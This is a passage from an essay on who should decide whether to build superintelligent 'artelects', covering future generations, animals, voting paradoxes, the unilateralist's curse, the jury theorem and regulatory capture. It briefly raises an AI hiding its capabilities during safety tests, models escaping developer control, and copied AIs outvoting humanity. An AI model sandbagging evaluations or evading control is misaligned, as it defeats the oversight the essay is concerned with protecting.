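Parents are the obvious guardians of their children's interests. Goodin discusses a proposal to give parents extra votes to cast for their children, and suspects that grandparents would be more disinterested. That may be true of school budgets, but it looks doubtful for artelects. In Bostrom's calculations, old people gain most from an early launch, so grandparents would have a strong personal reason to favor one.

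People who don't exist yet are harder to represent. Goodin calls them "ontologically disenfranchised", meaning that no reform could let them vote in a present election. Guardians need to know what someone's interests are and care enough to defend them, and both become less likely the further in the future that person lives. Goodin says that if everyone has two children and a generation lasts 30 years, each person will have 256 descendants in the generation alive after 300 years. The correct figure is 1,024, because the number doubles ten times, and this strengthens his point. Nobody can feel a parent's concern for 1,024 strangers, each of whom has 1,023 other ancestors just as close.

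For the distant future, Goodin therefore prefers public duties to personal guardians. One option is a Commissioner for the Future, who could complain, perhaps in court, when a government broke specific duties to later generations. Another is to reserve seats in parliament. Goodin admits that a majority could overrule or abolish the commissioner, but says that doing so would be undemocratic.

The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, thinks that reserved seats are a mistake, because future people could never hold their representatives to account. He also has a more basic objection, which starts from the point Shiller makes about climate policy, that large decisions change who will exist. Tännsjö divides future people into three groups:

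- Necessary people will exist whatever the decision is. A decision can affect them, but a few generations from now there will be hardly any of them.
- Actual people will exist because of the decision. They can't complain that another choice would have been better for them, because they would never have lived.
- Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had gone the other way. Nobody is there to have been affected.

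He concludes that ordinary political decisions don't affect people in the distant future, so the all-affected principle gives those people no claim to a say.

By this reasoning, if launching an artelect caused human extinction, there would be no later generations to count as affected, so the argument for hearing future people would disappear in exactly the case where humanity loses its whole future. Tännsjö applies the same reasoning to people whose lives would be so miserable that they would be better off not existing. He finds it hard to see how declining to create such people would affect them.

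However, he doesn't think these outcomes are acceptable. He believes that dumping nuclear waste on later generations is wrong, even though it may wrong nobody in particular. He thinks voters should treat the future as a moral question and try to answer it correctly, instead of adding up the interests of people who may never live.

The practical disagreement with Goodin is therefore smaller than it looks. A commissioner who enforces a duty to preserve a liveable world doesn't have to represent anyone in particular. Lagerspetz likewise thinks that speaking for the unborn might improve a decision, though he wouldn't call it participation.

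A commissioner would need clear instructions about artelects, though, because "future generations" is as ambiguous as Torres finds the word "human". If the phrase includes conscious machines, the commissioner might have to argue for building them.

### What is at stake for other animals

Animals can't consent or vote, but many of them can suffer, and an artelect might change their lives more than it changes people's. Farmed animals are the clearest case. Baum notes that robots already manage livestock in some places and could take over much more of the work, which is dangerous and unpleasant for people.

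Baum argues that if those robots learned their values only from humans, they could continue the violence of factory farming. They could even make it worse, because a farmhand may feel some pity for an animal while a distant manager feels none. If the robots also learned from the animals, they might find ways to treat them better without producing less food or, in the extreme case, decide to set them free.

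Animals would have more to gain and more to lose if humanity built an artelect. It might develop meat that needs no animals and cure diseases in wild ones. It might also find ways to confine farm animals even more tightly at a lower cost, or clear wild habitats to make room for power stations and computers.

Animals' interests can also conflict with human survival. A launch that killed every person and left other species alone would end factory farming. Someone who spoke only for farmed chickens might therefore accept a risk of human extinction that hardly any human would.

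### Ways of counting animals

One approach is to weight each animal's interests and add them to everyone else's. Baum mentions the argument that animals should count for less than humans because humans are more cognitively sophisticated. But the same argument would make humans count for less than artelects, so anyone who wants to give humans more weight than animals and no less than artelects needs a different reason.

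The weights also matter because there are so many animals. If each of 25 billion farmed chickens counted for one-hundredth of a person, together they would count as much as 250 million people. At one-tenth, they would count as much as 2.5 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these weights. The evidence about which animals are sentient is also uncertain. Baum cites inconclusive research on fish and a study suggesting that crayfish may be sentient.

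Human guardians could also speak for other species. Courts already allow something similar when they accept briefs from groups speaking for environmental interests. Goodin thinks guardians work best when they are close to those they speak for, as parents are to children, but few people have that kind of relationship with battery hens.

Guardians can misrepresent animals without meaning to. Baum points out that cows and frogs can't answer a survey. People can watch their behaviour or scan their brains, but must then make sweeping assumptions about what the results mean. Guardians may also bring their own causes, and the animals can't correct or dismiss them. A conservationist may want to cull deer to save a forest, while an animal welfare campaigner may want to protect each deer, and both could claim to speak for nature. One guardian of the chickens could vote to build artelects in the hope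 of meat without animals, and another could vote against it for fear of bigger farms.

Whoever appoints a guardian could also easily pick one who will give the answer they want. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists giving standing only to allies as one way to rig a collective decision. An AI company that chose the guardian for animals could pick an ally while appearing generous.

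A more ambitious idea is to include non-humans in citizens' assemblies, groups of people chosen by lot to discuss a public question. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, calls this "more-than-human" governance, which aims to govern with the living world as well as for it. DemocracyNext's *Governing with the more than human world* calls the idea of simply placing a plant at the table a caricature.

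Interest in representing other species in governance is growing. *More-than-human governance experiments in Europe* (Chwalisz and Reid, 2024) surveys the trends, opportunities and challenges. DemocracyNext has brought together people working on projects such as Club Real's Organisms Democracy and a Dutch assembly on the needs of a forest.

DemocracyNext planned two experiments with the University of Sydney to test different ways of including non-humans in real decisions. One was in adaptation planning in Australia and the other in a European citizens' assembly on climate or biodiversity. In October 2025, the university's *Including the more than human in decision making* (2025) was still advertising for a European assembly to join in 2026 or 2027.

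So the case for these assemblies rests more on argument than on results. DemocracyNext itself calls it "far from obvious" how, or even whether, people can meaningfully involve other species in governance. It also worries that the work looks elitist or out of touch to people who think politics is already failing them.

A more modest arrangement seems better for a decision about artelects. Decision-makers could be required to publish an assessment of the likely effects on farmed and wild animals, and advocates with different views could challenge it. That would inform voters about animals' interests without anyone having to decide how much a chicken counts relative to a person. The drawback is that voters could ignore the assessment.

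### Whether a possible artelect has a claim to be created

If an artelect turned out to be conscious, the decision to build it would affect it more than anyone else, which might suggest that someone should speak for it now. Baum considers the similar case of posthumans, people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer human in the ordinary sense. If posthumans had standing before they existed, their wish to come into existence could weigh against humans' wish to stay as they are.

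A being that doesn't exist has no wishes. By Arrhenius's measure, it has no stake in the decision either, because if nobody builds it, there is no second outcome to compare. For Tännsjö, it is a merely possible being.

Recognizing claims from artelects that don't yet exist would also make any decision impossible, because engineers could build countless different artelects, many of which would want incompatible things. If each had a claim to exist, so would every child a couple could have had but didn't. Many Cosmists think the world would be better with happy artelects in it. People can offer this as a reason to build them, but it doesn't give the artelects themselves a claim to be heard.

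The position changes once an artelect is built, because decisions to copy, alter or delete it would then affect something that already exists. Baum reports three conditions that the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard proposed for giving an AI legal standing: complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue the good of a group. Baum thinks the conditions for moral standing should be lower, since a being's interests can count even if it can't take part in a court case. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues instead that nobody should build machines that would deserve standing.

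If artelects had equal votes, they could quickly take control of every decision, because their owners could copy them. Anyone able to run nine billion copies would have more voters than humanity. To prevent this, people could deny AIs the vote, which Baum compares to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority excluded the black majority.

The comparison with South Africa's Black majority is less convincing when a company can manufacture voters to win an election. It might be fair to give all copies of one mind a single vote, but the copies would have different experiences and might come to disagree. Voting rules are much easier to settle before artelects exist, which is another reason not to rush to create them.

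### How the method of counting can change the answer

Baum mainly discusses AI designed to follow society's combined values. Baum argues that this approach can't spare designers from imposing their own values on everyone else, as some hope, because society has no single set of combined values. Someone first has to choose whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). A referendum on artelects requires the same three choices.

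Suppose 100 adults vote on whether to launch an artelect now, and 55 say yes. They then decide to include 30 children, roughly matching children's share of the world's population, and guardians vote on the children's behalf.

| Who counts | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 adults | 55 | 45 |
| The adults and 30 children, whose guardians all vote to wait | 55 | 75 |
| The same people, with a third of a vote for each child | 55 | 55 |
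| The adults, the 30 children with full votes, and 30 copies of an AI that wants a launch | 85 | 75 |

Adding the children reverses the result, and adding the AI copies reverses it again. None of the adults has changed their mind.

The guardians' votes also depend on how they measure the children's interests. They might all vote to wait if asked to give the children the best chance of growing up, but some might vote to launch if asked to give them the longest expected lives. If 11 of the 30 guardians switched, launching would win by 66 votes to 64.

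The same difficulty arises with adults who can speak for themselves. Baum describes an environmentalist who likes to drive fast. A self-driving car that copied her behaviour would drive fast, while one that asked for her opinion would save energy. Similarly, someone may use AI every day and still tell a pollster that companies should stop developing it.

Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The rates ranged from minus 6%, which values later gains more than present ones, to infinity, which gives the future no value. In Bostrom's example, a 3% discount rate alone more than halved the break-even risk. A researcher could therefore make a launch look attractive or reckless just by choosing which study to use.

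**Aggregation.** Even when everyone's views are clear, there may be no single way to combine them. Baum uses a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Here it is with three of the options for artelects:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Build soon | Build at an agreed pace | Never build |
| Y | Build at an agreed pace | Never build | Build soon |
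| Z | Never build | Build soon | Build at an agreed pace |

Z's order is unusual but makes sense if Z fears that an agreed pace would leave artelects permanently in the hands of a few governments. Two of the three voters prefer building soon to an agreed pace, two prefer an agreed pace to never building, and two prefer never building to building soon, so every option loses to another.

If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. Starting with "soon" against "agreed pace" leads to never building, while starting with "agreed pace" against "never" leads to building soon.

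Weighing preferences by how strongly people hold them might break the deadlock. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Baum discusses, suggested that a strong preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The smaller group would have to care more than six times as much per person. There is no agreed way to compare strength of feeling between people, and some hold values that they refuse to trade at all. If one voter thinks that risking extinction is absolutely forbidden and another thinks the same about banning research, giving both views infinite weight doesn't determine which should prevail.

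Baum's later paper shows how people could exploit these choices. They might draw voting districts in their own favour or ask loaded questions. In the most extreme case, they might kill their opponents, so that an AI following the values of everyone still alive would do what the killers wanted. A vote can't settle the rules against this, because those rules determine what counts as the result of the vote. People have to argue for them, as with the boundary problem.

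Organisers could at least set the rules before they know how anyone will vote, and publish the result under several reasonable ways of counting. In the first table, waiting wins if each child has half a vote, and launching wins if each has a quarter. A result that depends on such a choice is a weak basis for an irreversible decision.

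## Whether publics should decide rather than companies, experts or governments

In an interview broadcast in November 2025 on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). At the time, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, so companies largely policed themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Bolt (2026) revisited the exchange a year later in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*.

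Amodei's reply admits that he has no mandate. It leaves open who should decide instead, and how much they should get to decide.

### What Amodei would leave to the public

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that slower progress would allow more time for public debate. Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

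The same month, Amodei called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology at all (quoted in Rupar, 2026). When CBS asked whether he would give it up to the government, he answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, which he expected to take years.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great and he believes that AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By "we" he means Anthropic,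 so the company would still decide whether to continue.

Later that month, Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei angrily denied this. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up democratic legitimacy or people's right to govern themselves. He distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

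The journalist Garrison Lovely replied within hours. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone else. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Lovely compares such exercises to market research, because the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. He also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to letting governments have a say in their use.

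Lovely goes too far when he writes that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position to any government. Amodei is asking for a binding speed limit, and a company that obeys one is subordinate in the way that matters here. Lovely is also guessing when he says that no public would vote for this technology. But his main point still holds. Amodei's reasons against a pause may be good, but they don't justify deciding without voters, who could hear those reasons and accept or reject them.

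### Asking first whether to build

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal had made a fuller version of this argument in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024). They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches the median human at any cognitive task. An artelect would be far more capable than that, so if their argument holds for AGI, it should hold more strongly for artelects.

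Lazar and Pascal object that public debate has been about guardrails, rules that make development less harmful, when people have never approved the development itself. They write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever invites the input has already set the agenda. A company might ask the public how politely a model should refuse a request without asking whether to train the next one. They add that investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company will end up setting its agenda, whatever its charter says.

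Even if a public said yes, Lazar and Pascal would want strong oversight and a publicly funded developer working alongside the private ones. A public developer would remove the profit motive from part of the work, but it could still have other bad motives, such as wanting to beat another state's laboratory.

They cite human cloning, which societies have largely prevented, as evidence that the public can refuse a technology. It does show that progress isn't automatic, but cloning people offered little money and no military advantage. An artelect could bring a great deal of both, so a public refusal would be much harder to maintain.

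### Reasons for a public decision

People who want publics to decide rely on several different arguments, and these don't all support the same arrangement.

**Political equality.** If nobody is born with more right to rule than anyone else, everyone should have an equal say, directly or through representatives, in a decision that reshapes everyone's life. A company that decides alone treats its judgement as worth more than everyone else's, which would be objectionable even if the company turned out to be right. Equality doesn't require a vote on every invention, though. It matters most when one group's choice settles the conditions everyone else has to live under.

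**Self-government.** Lazar and Pascal worry that AGI could end democracy without any machine rebelling. A system that is better than people at most tasks will probably be better at drafting and enforcing rules, so clubs, workplaces and ministries will be tempted to let it do both. People may then let it choose which problems to work on, and eventually set their priorities. Altman has called such a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei agrees with him on this. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then still be able to vote but have very little control.

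A vote on artelects could be one of the last decisions humans make for themselves. That is a strong reason to hold the vote before any are built, but also a reason to doubt how much it could authorise, because a majority that votes to give up self-government also gives it up for everyone who voted no and for people born later.

**Dispersed knowledge.** No small group knows everything relevant to the decision. Amodei expects that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Engineers may be best able to predict whether that will happen, but the people in those jobs know more about what losing them would do to their families and towns. Such knowledge helps mainly with judging how good or bad an outcome would be, and much less with estimating whether a particular system will deceive its makers.

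**Protection from self-interested deciders.** In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, accepts that Amodei's worries may be sincere but notes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), observes that Amodei is very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale.

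Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its example pushes rivals to behave better. He has also admitted that the company works under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher who resigned in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there. Even if Amodei is honest, the person who judges whether a system is safe enough to release shouldn't be someone who would lose a fortune by deciding it isn't.

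Politicians have interests of their own, but voters can normally punish them at the next election. This protects people less well against a single irreversible act. If a president approved a launch that killed everyone, there would be no next election. The protection therefore has to come before the launch, through open debate and a formal power to refuse.

Electing a government doesn't give the public much say over whether to build an artelect. People vote for a party because of taxes, migration, health care and many other things, so an election victory is weak evidence of whether they want one. If a government approved an artelect in a secret defence programme, it would have a mandate to govern, but the public would have had hardly more say than if a company had made the decision.

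### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument against letting companies decide separately applies even if all of them are selfless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who care only about the common good and who each have the power to do something that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, it will be done more often than is best.

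Suppose launching an artelect would in fact be a mistake. Five laboratories each study the question, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should launch. Any one of them can act alone. The chance that a given laboratory holds back is 0.9, and the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So the chance that at least one launches is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With ten laboratories it is 65%. If the five decided by majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1%.

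The cause is a selection effect. Suppose the five laboratories estimate the risk of catastrophe at 2%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 30%, and each would launch at anything under 5%. The average estimate is 14.4%, but the laboratory that estimates 2% launches anyway. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) introduces the problem through the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the item's value.

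The figure of 41% applies if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Real laboratories hire from the same universities, use similar methods and read each other's papers. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 10%, so the real chance is probably between the two. Competition raises it, because a laboratory that expects a rival to launch has less reason to hold back.

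Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", on which people in this position should lean towards what the group as a whole would decide. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes the opposite side. That view has some merit, because reformers, whistleblowers and scientists with unpopular theories have often been right to act without waiting for their peers. But most of them did things that others could later dispute or undo, and the case for conformity is much stronger when one actor's mistake would be permanent.

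The curse also works in reverse. If a launch would be right and each of five bodies has a veto, a 10% chance of error in each gives a 41% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. This is another reason to be wary of giving everyone a veto, although a wrongful refusal can be reconsidered.

Democracy within each country does not remove the problem either. If five countries each hold a fair referendum, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a launch, the chance that at least one approves is again 41%. Five separate publics can suffer from the curse just as five companies can. A joint decision removes the problem, as does an agreement that nobody will act without one.

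### When a majority is likely to be right

A joint decision isn't much use if the group usually gets the answer wrong. The best-known mathematical argument that large groups get it right is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, when each voter has the same chance p of being right and votes independently. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

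With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the same sum is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Even a tiny advantage grows large in a big group, and so does a tiny disadvantage:

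| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

So the theorem doesn't settle whether to trust the public on artelects, because the result depends heavily on whether ordinary voters are slightly more or slightly less likely to be right than a coin flip. Voters can draw on experience in everyday matters, but on artelects they have films, advertising and the statements of companies with a stake in the outcome, which could easily push most people in the same wrong direction.

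The assumption that voters judge independently is just as doubtful. Suppose 1,001 voters each copy one of 11 commentators, with 91 voters following each, and each commentator is right 51% of the time. There are then only 11 independent opinions, and the majority is right about 53% of the time, instead of the 74% expected if all 1,001 voters judged independently. People can discuss a question without ruining the result, since discussion can raise everyone's chance of being right, but the result suffers when they stop checking what they are told.

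A deeper problem is that people may all rely on the same evidence. If an AI hides what it can do during safety tests, as Häggström fears a capable one might, the published results will mislead everyone who reads them carefully, and adding more careful readers won't correct the error. Such a shared error could well happen because companies hold most of the relevant evidence.

The same mathematics applies to experts. A panel of 11 independent specialists who are each right 70% of the time reaches the right answer about 92% of the time. That makes the panel more reliable than 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, but less reliable than 10,001 such voters. However, specialists who trained together and work for the same few companies aren't independent either.

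The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. "Will this system try to escape human control?" has one, even if nobody knows it. "Is a 2% risk of extinction worth taking for the chance to cure cancer?" may not, or at least there is no agreed way to check it. The theorem gives no reason to think that either a crowd or a panel has special insight into questions like the second, so the case for letting the public decide them has to rest on the argument from political equality.

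### Rule by the knowledgeable

The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks the public's ignorance weakens its claim to decide. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he defends "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. In his main argument, he compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence or convicted someone out of spite, the defendant would have a right not to be bound by the verdict. Voters also impose decisions on other people, so Brennan argues that those people have a right to a competent and conscientious electorate. A single vote among millions almost never changes the result, so each voter has little reason to become more competent or conscientious.

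Brennan discusses several remedies, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic knowledge or letting a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws. In another version, everyone votes and answers factual questions, and statisticians estimate how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed.

The argument seems unusually strong in the case of artelects because the subject is technical, a mistake could kill everyone, and people who studied it would suffer for the carelessness of those who didn't.

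The philosopher David Estlund gave a well-known reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone who knows more about nutrition than her neighbour still has no right to choose his dinner. Brennan's jury comparison partly meets this objection, because he uses it to argue only that incompetent people lack authority, but it doesn't show that competent people have it. Jurors are ordinary people chosen by lot, and the usual remedy for an ignorant jury is to give it better evidence.

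Who would pass the test is also a practical problem. The people who know most about advanced AI include many whose income depends on building it. If Critch's impression is roughly right, a noticeable minority of them would be comfortable with AI replacing humanity. An exam on machine learning would select for technical skill and might also select for unusual values.

Experts disagree about how large the risk is and how much of it is tolerable, so a rule that experts should decide would first need someone to choose among them. Brennan's case is convincing on questions such as whether a safety test works, but much less so on how much danger other people should have to live with.

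### Objections to democratising AI

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who works on technology and public policy, makes a different objection in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He isn't defending rule by experts or companies. His target is the popular demand that more people should take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that:

- the demand rests on weak grounds, because much of AI development isn't the kind of thing that needs democratic legitimation;
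- it duplicates the work of existing institutions;
- participation uses a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own;
- participants can overlook important moral problems;
- and participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

He would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executive bodies that already govern.

Himmelreich's argument is persuasive about ordinary AI but applies poorly to artelects. People shouldn't have to attend meetings about every spam filter, and those with free evenings to attend aren't a fair sample of those affected. But a company that exposes the whole world to a risk of death is exercising power over people whether or not it passes any laws, so it's hard to deny that this power needs to be legitimate. The objection that public decision-making would duplicate existing institutions also requires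 an institution with the job of approving or rejecting artelects, and there isn't one. The effort of consulting people matters less when the question is this large and comes up rarely. Himmelreich's preferred remedy could still be part of the answer, since a public decision needs competent agencies to carry it out.

Other critics appeal to the freedom to innovate. They point out that the public didn't vote on the printing press, and that a majority can be timid, especially about a product whose benefits it hasn't seen. If every new idea needed permission, people would miss out on many good things and never know it. The best reply is that this freedom has limits when other people bear the danger. Drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine, and nobody may build a nuclear reactor without a license. Someone can support a wide freedom to build useful software without accepting a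 right to risk other people's lives.

### Speed and secrecy

Democracies are slow, and by the time a parliament has finished its hearings, the systems it studied may be two generations old. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI meeting politics to the scene in *The Lord of the Rings* where two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. In February 2026 he told Patel that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do it yet "because the legislative process is so slow".

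The speed of development is a problem for detailed technical rules. It is a weaker objection to a public decision about whether to launch, because the pace is partly a matter of choice. Amodei himself says that slowing down would give society time to deliberate. Companies that move too fast for consultation can't use their speed to justify not consulting anyone.

The default matters here too. If companies may launch unless a parliament stops them, a slow parliament lets them go ahead. Requiring its approval first would block launches until it decides, and it would need to act quickly only once, to pass the law that sets this default. Waiting has a drawback, since Bostrom would count the people who die of curable diseases while the politicians talk. Setting a deadline for the decision would be a better way to limit those deaths than skipping it.

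Secrecy is a harder problem, because voters need evidence but publishing everything about a dangerous system could help terrorists, thieves and rival states. A company can also cite security to hide embarrassing findings, and outsiders can't easily tell when it does. Parliaments already handle a similar problem with committees that hear secret evidence about spying and defence. For artelects, members with security clearance could examine the full record and publish their conclusions, including where they disagree and how much they had to leave out. The public would have to trust the committee, and would learn less than it would from an open debate.

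People can make much of the decision without secret information. They don't need to see a model's code to discuss what risk of extinction would make them refuse a launch, or who should own the benefits.

### Oppression and capture

A public can decide democratically to do something terrible to some of its members. A majority might approve an artelect that served only its own ethnic group, or use one to watch and control a minority, which could then never resist again. Majorities have oppressed people with far weaker tools. Constitutions therefore limit what an ordinary vote can decide, and courts enforce those limits. The limits would have to apply to any decision on artelects, but they may fail because a government with an artelect might be able to ignore its courts.

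However, this objection does not support leaving the decision to companies or experts. A small group in charge of an artelect could oppress the majority as well as a minority. Amodei's fear of a single abusive government is a good reason to divide power among several bodies, and it applies equally to a single firm.

One risk is capture, in which an industry gains control of the people who are supposed to regulate it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political fund that campaigns for AI safety and regulation. Investors in OpenAI support opposing funds. Voters may therefore have to choose between candidates who both depend on money from AI companies and their investors.

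Companies also help to write the rules. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, describes a bill that Anthropic was offering to American lawmakers in October. It would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant says the generous reading of the bill is mistaken and calls the bill "a bad joke".

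That is harsh, because American law had not provided a power to stop a release. But the wording matters. Under a rule like this, officials have to identify a danger before they can act, whereas Häggström wants developers to show that a system is safe. The word "imminent" could also exclude a system that behaves well for two years before misbehaving. A company that drafts the threshold therefore makes part of the decision that the threshold is meant to take away from it.

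A captured regulator can be worse than none, because it gives the industry's choice an appearance of public approval and can shut out competitors. The AI scientist Yann LeCun made the complaint about competitors when he accused Anthropic of frightening legislators into restricting models that anyone can download.

One way to reduce capture is to give part of the decision to people who don't have to finance election campaigns. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Lobbyists could still try to influence its members, or the experts who brief them, but they couldn't offer help with re-election. The section on deliberation covers which tasks would suit such an assembly.

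### Publics that set the limit and experts who check it

Most of these objections apply to a public that decides everything. The public could instead decide what artelects would be for and how much risk is acceptable, and leave experts to judge whether a system stays within that limit. This fits the jury theorem fairly well, because it gives the factual question to the people most likely to answer it correctly.

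Nuclear safety offers a partial model. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. The commissioners were appointed officials, so the public didn't vote on the goal, but it shows how a judgement about acceptable danger can become a number that engineers test designs against. The engineers also had records of how pumps and valves fail, but no such records exist for artelects.

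The main arrangements differ in who controls each part:

| Arrangement | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who judges a system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company | The company, with outside evaluators watching | The company can relax its own limit |
| Expert agency | The agency | The agency | Nobody asks the public how much risk it will accept |
| Public limit, expert test | The public or its representatives | The agency | Experts can change the result through their methods |
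| Two approvals | The public or its representatives | The agency and the public, who must both say yes | It blocks more good launches |

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can report a problem but can't stop a launch informs the public without giving it any control.

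Separating values from facts is also harder than it sounds. Suppose a public sets the limit at a 1% chance of catastrophe and ten experts examine a system. Nine put the risk at 0.5% and one puts it at 20%. The system passes if the limit applies to the median estimate, 0.5%, but fails if it applies to the average, 2.45%. Choosing between the two is partly a value judgment, because it decides how much weight to give a lone pessimist when everything could be lost. The public or its representatives would have to settle this in advance, along with who appoints the experts and whether the limit covers each system separately or all of them together.

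Requiring two approvals makes a fatal mistake less likely. If the 1,001 voters who reach the right answer 74% of the time and the 11 specialists who reach it 92% of the time err independently, the specialists alone would approve a dangerous system about 8% of the time, while both groups would approve it only about 2% of the time. But requiring both approvals would also block a good system about 32% of the time, compared with 8% for the specialists alone. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how soon the groups can reconsider the system and how many people die in the meantime.

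None of these arrangements should begin by asking people what level of risk is acceptable. If people are asked only for a number, someone else has already decided whether to build artelects at all, which is what Lazar and Pascal object to. Someone who thinks humanity shouldn't build artelects at any level of risk needs a way to say so. Answering "zero" is a poor substitute, because officials would probably assume that person had misunderstood the question.

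## What people say when they are asked

When de Garis held votes after his talks, he asked whether people "feel personally that humanity should build artilects" despite the risk. They could answer only yes or no, and the split was usually between 40/60 and 60/40.

These votes are weak evidence of what anyone outside the room thinks. The voters had chosen to attend a talk on artilects and had just heard one man's account of them. De Garis gives no dates or audience sizes. The differences between audiences may be due to chance, because a random sample of 100 people from an evenly split population will usually divide somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40.

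De Garis thought the even split would make an artilect war more bitter. But he noticed that most people, like him, were highly ambivalent. A yes-or-no vote can split 50/50 among ambivalent people just as it can between two hostile camps, but ambivalent people are much less likely to fight.

### Three American surveys

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a much better survey in October 2025. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, and its full report is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that far exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The description listed what such systems could do and mentioned that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme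 risks.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Another 16% gave ambiguous answers, and 16% accepted development under current conditions. Only 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

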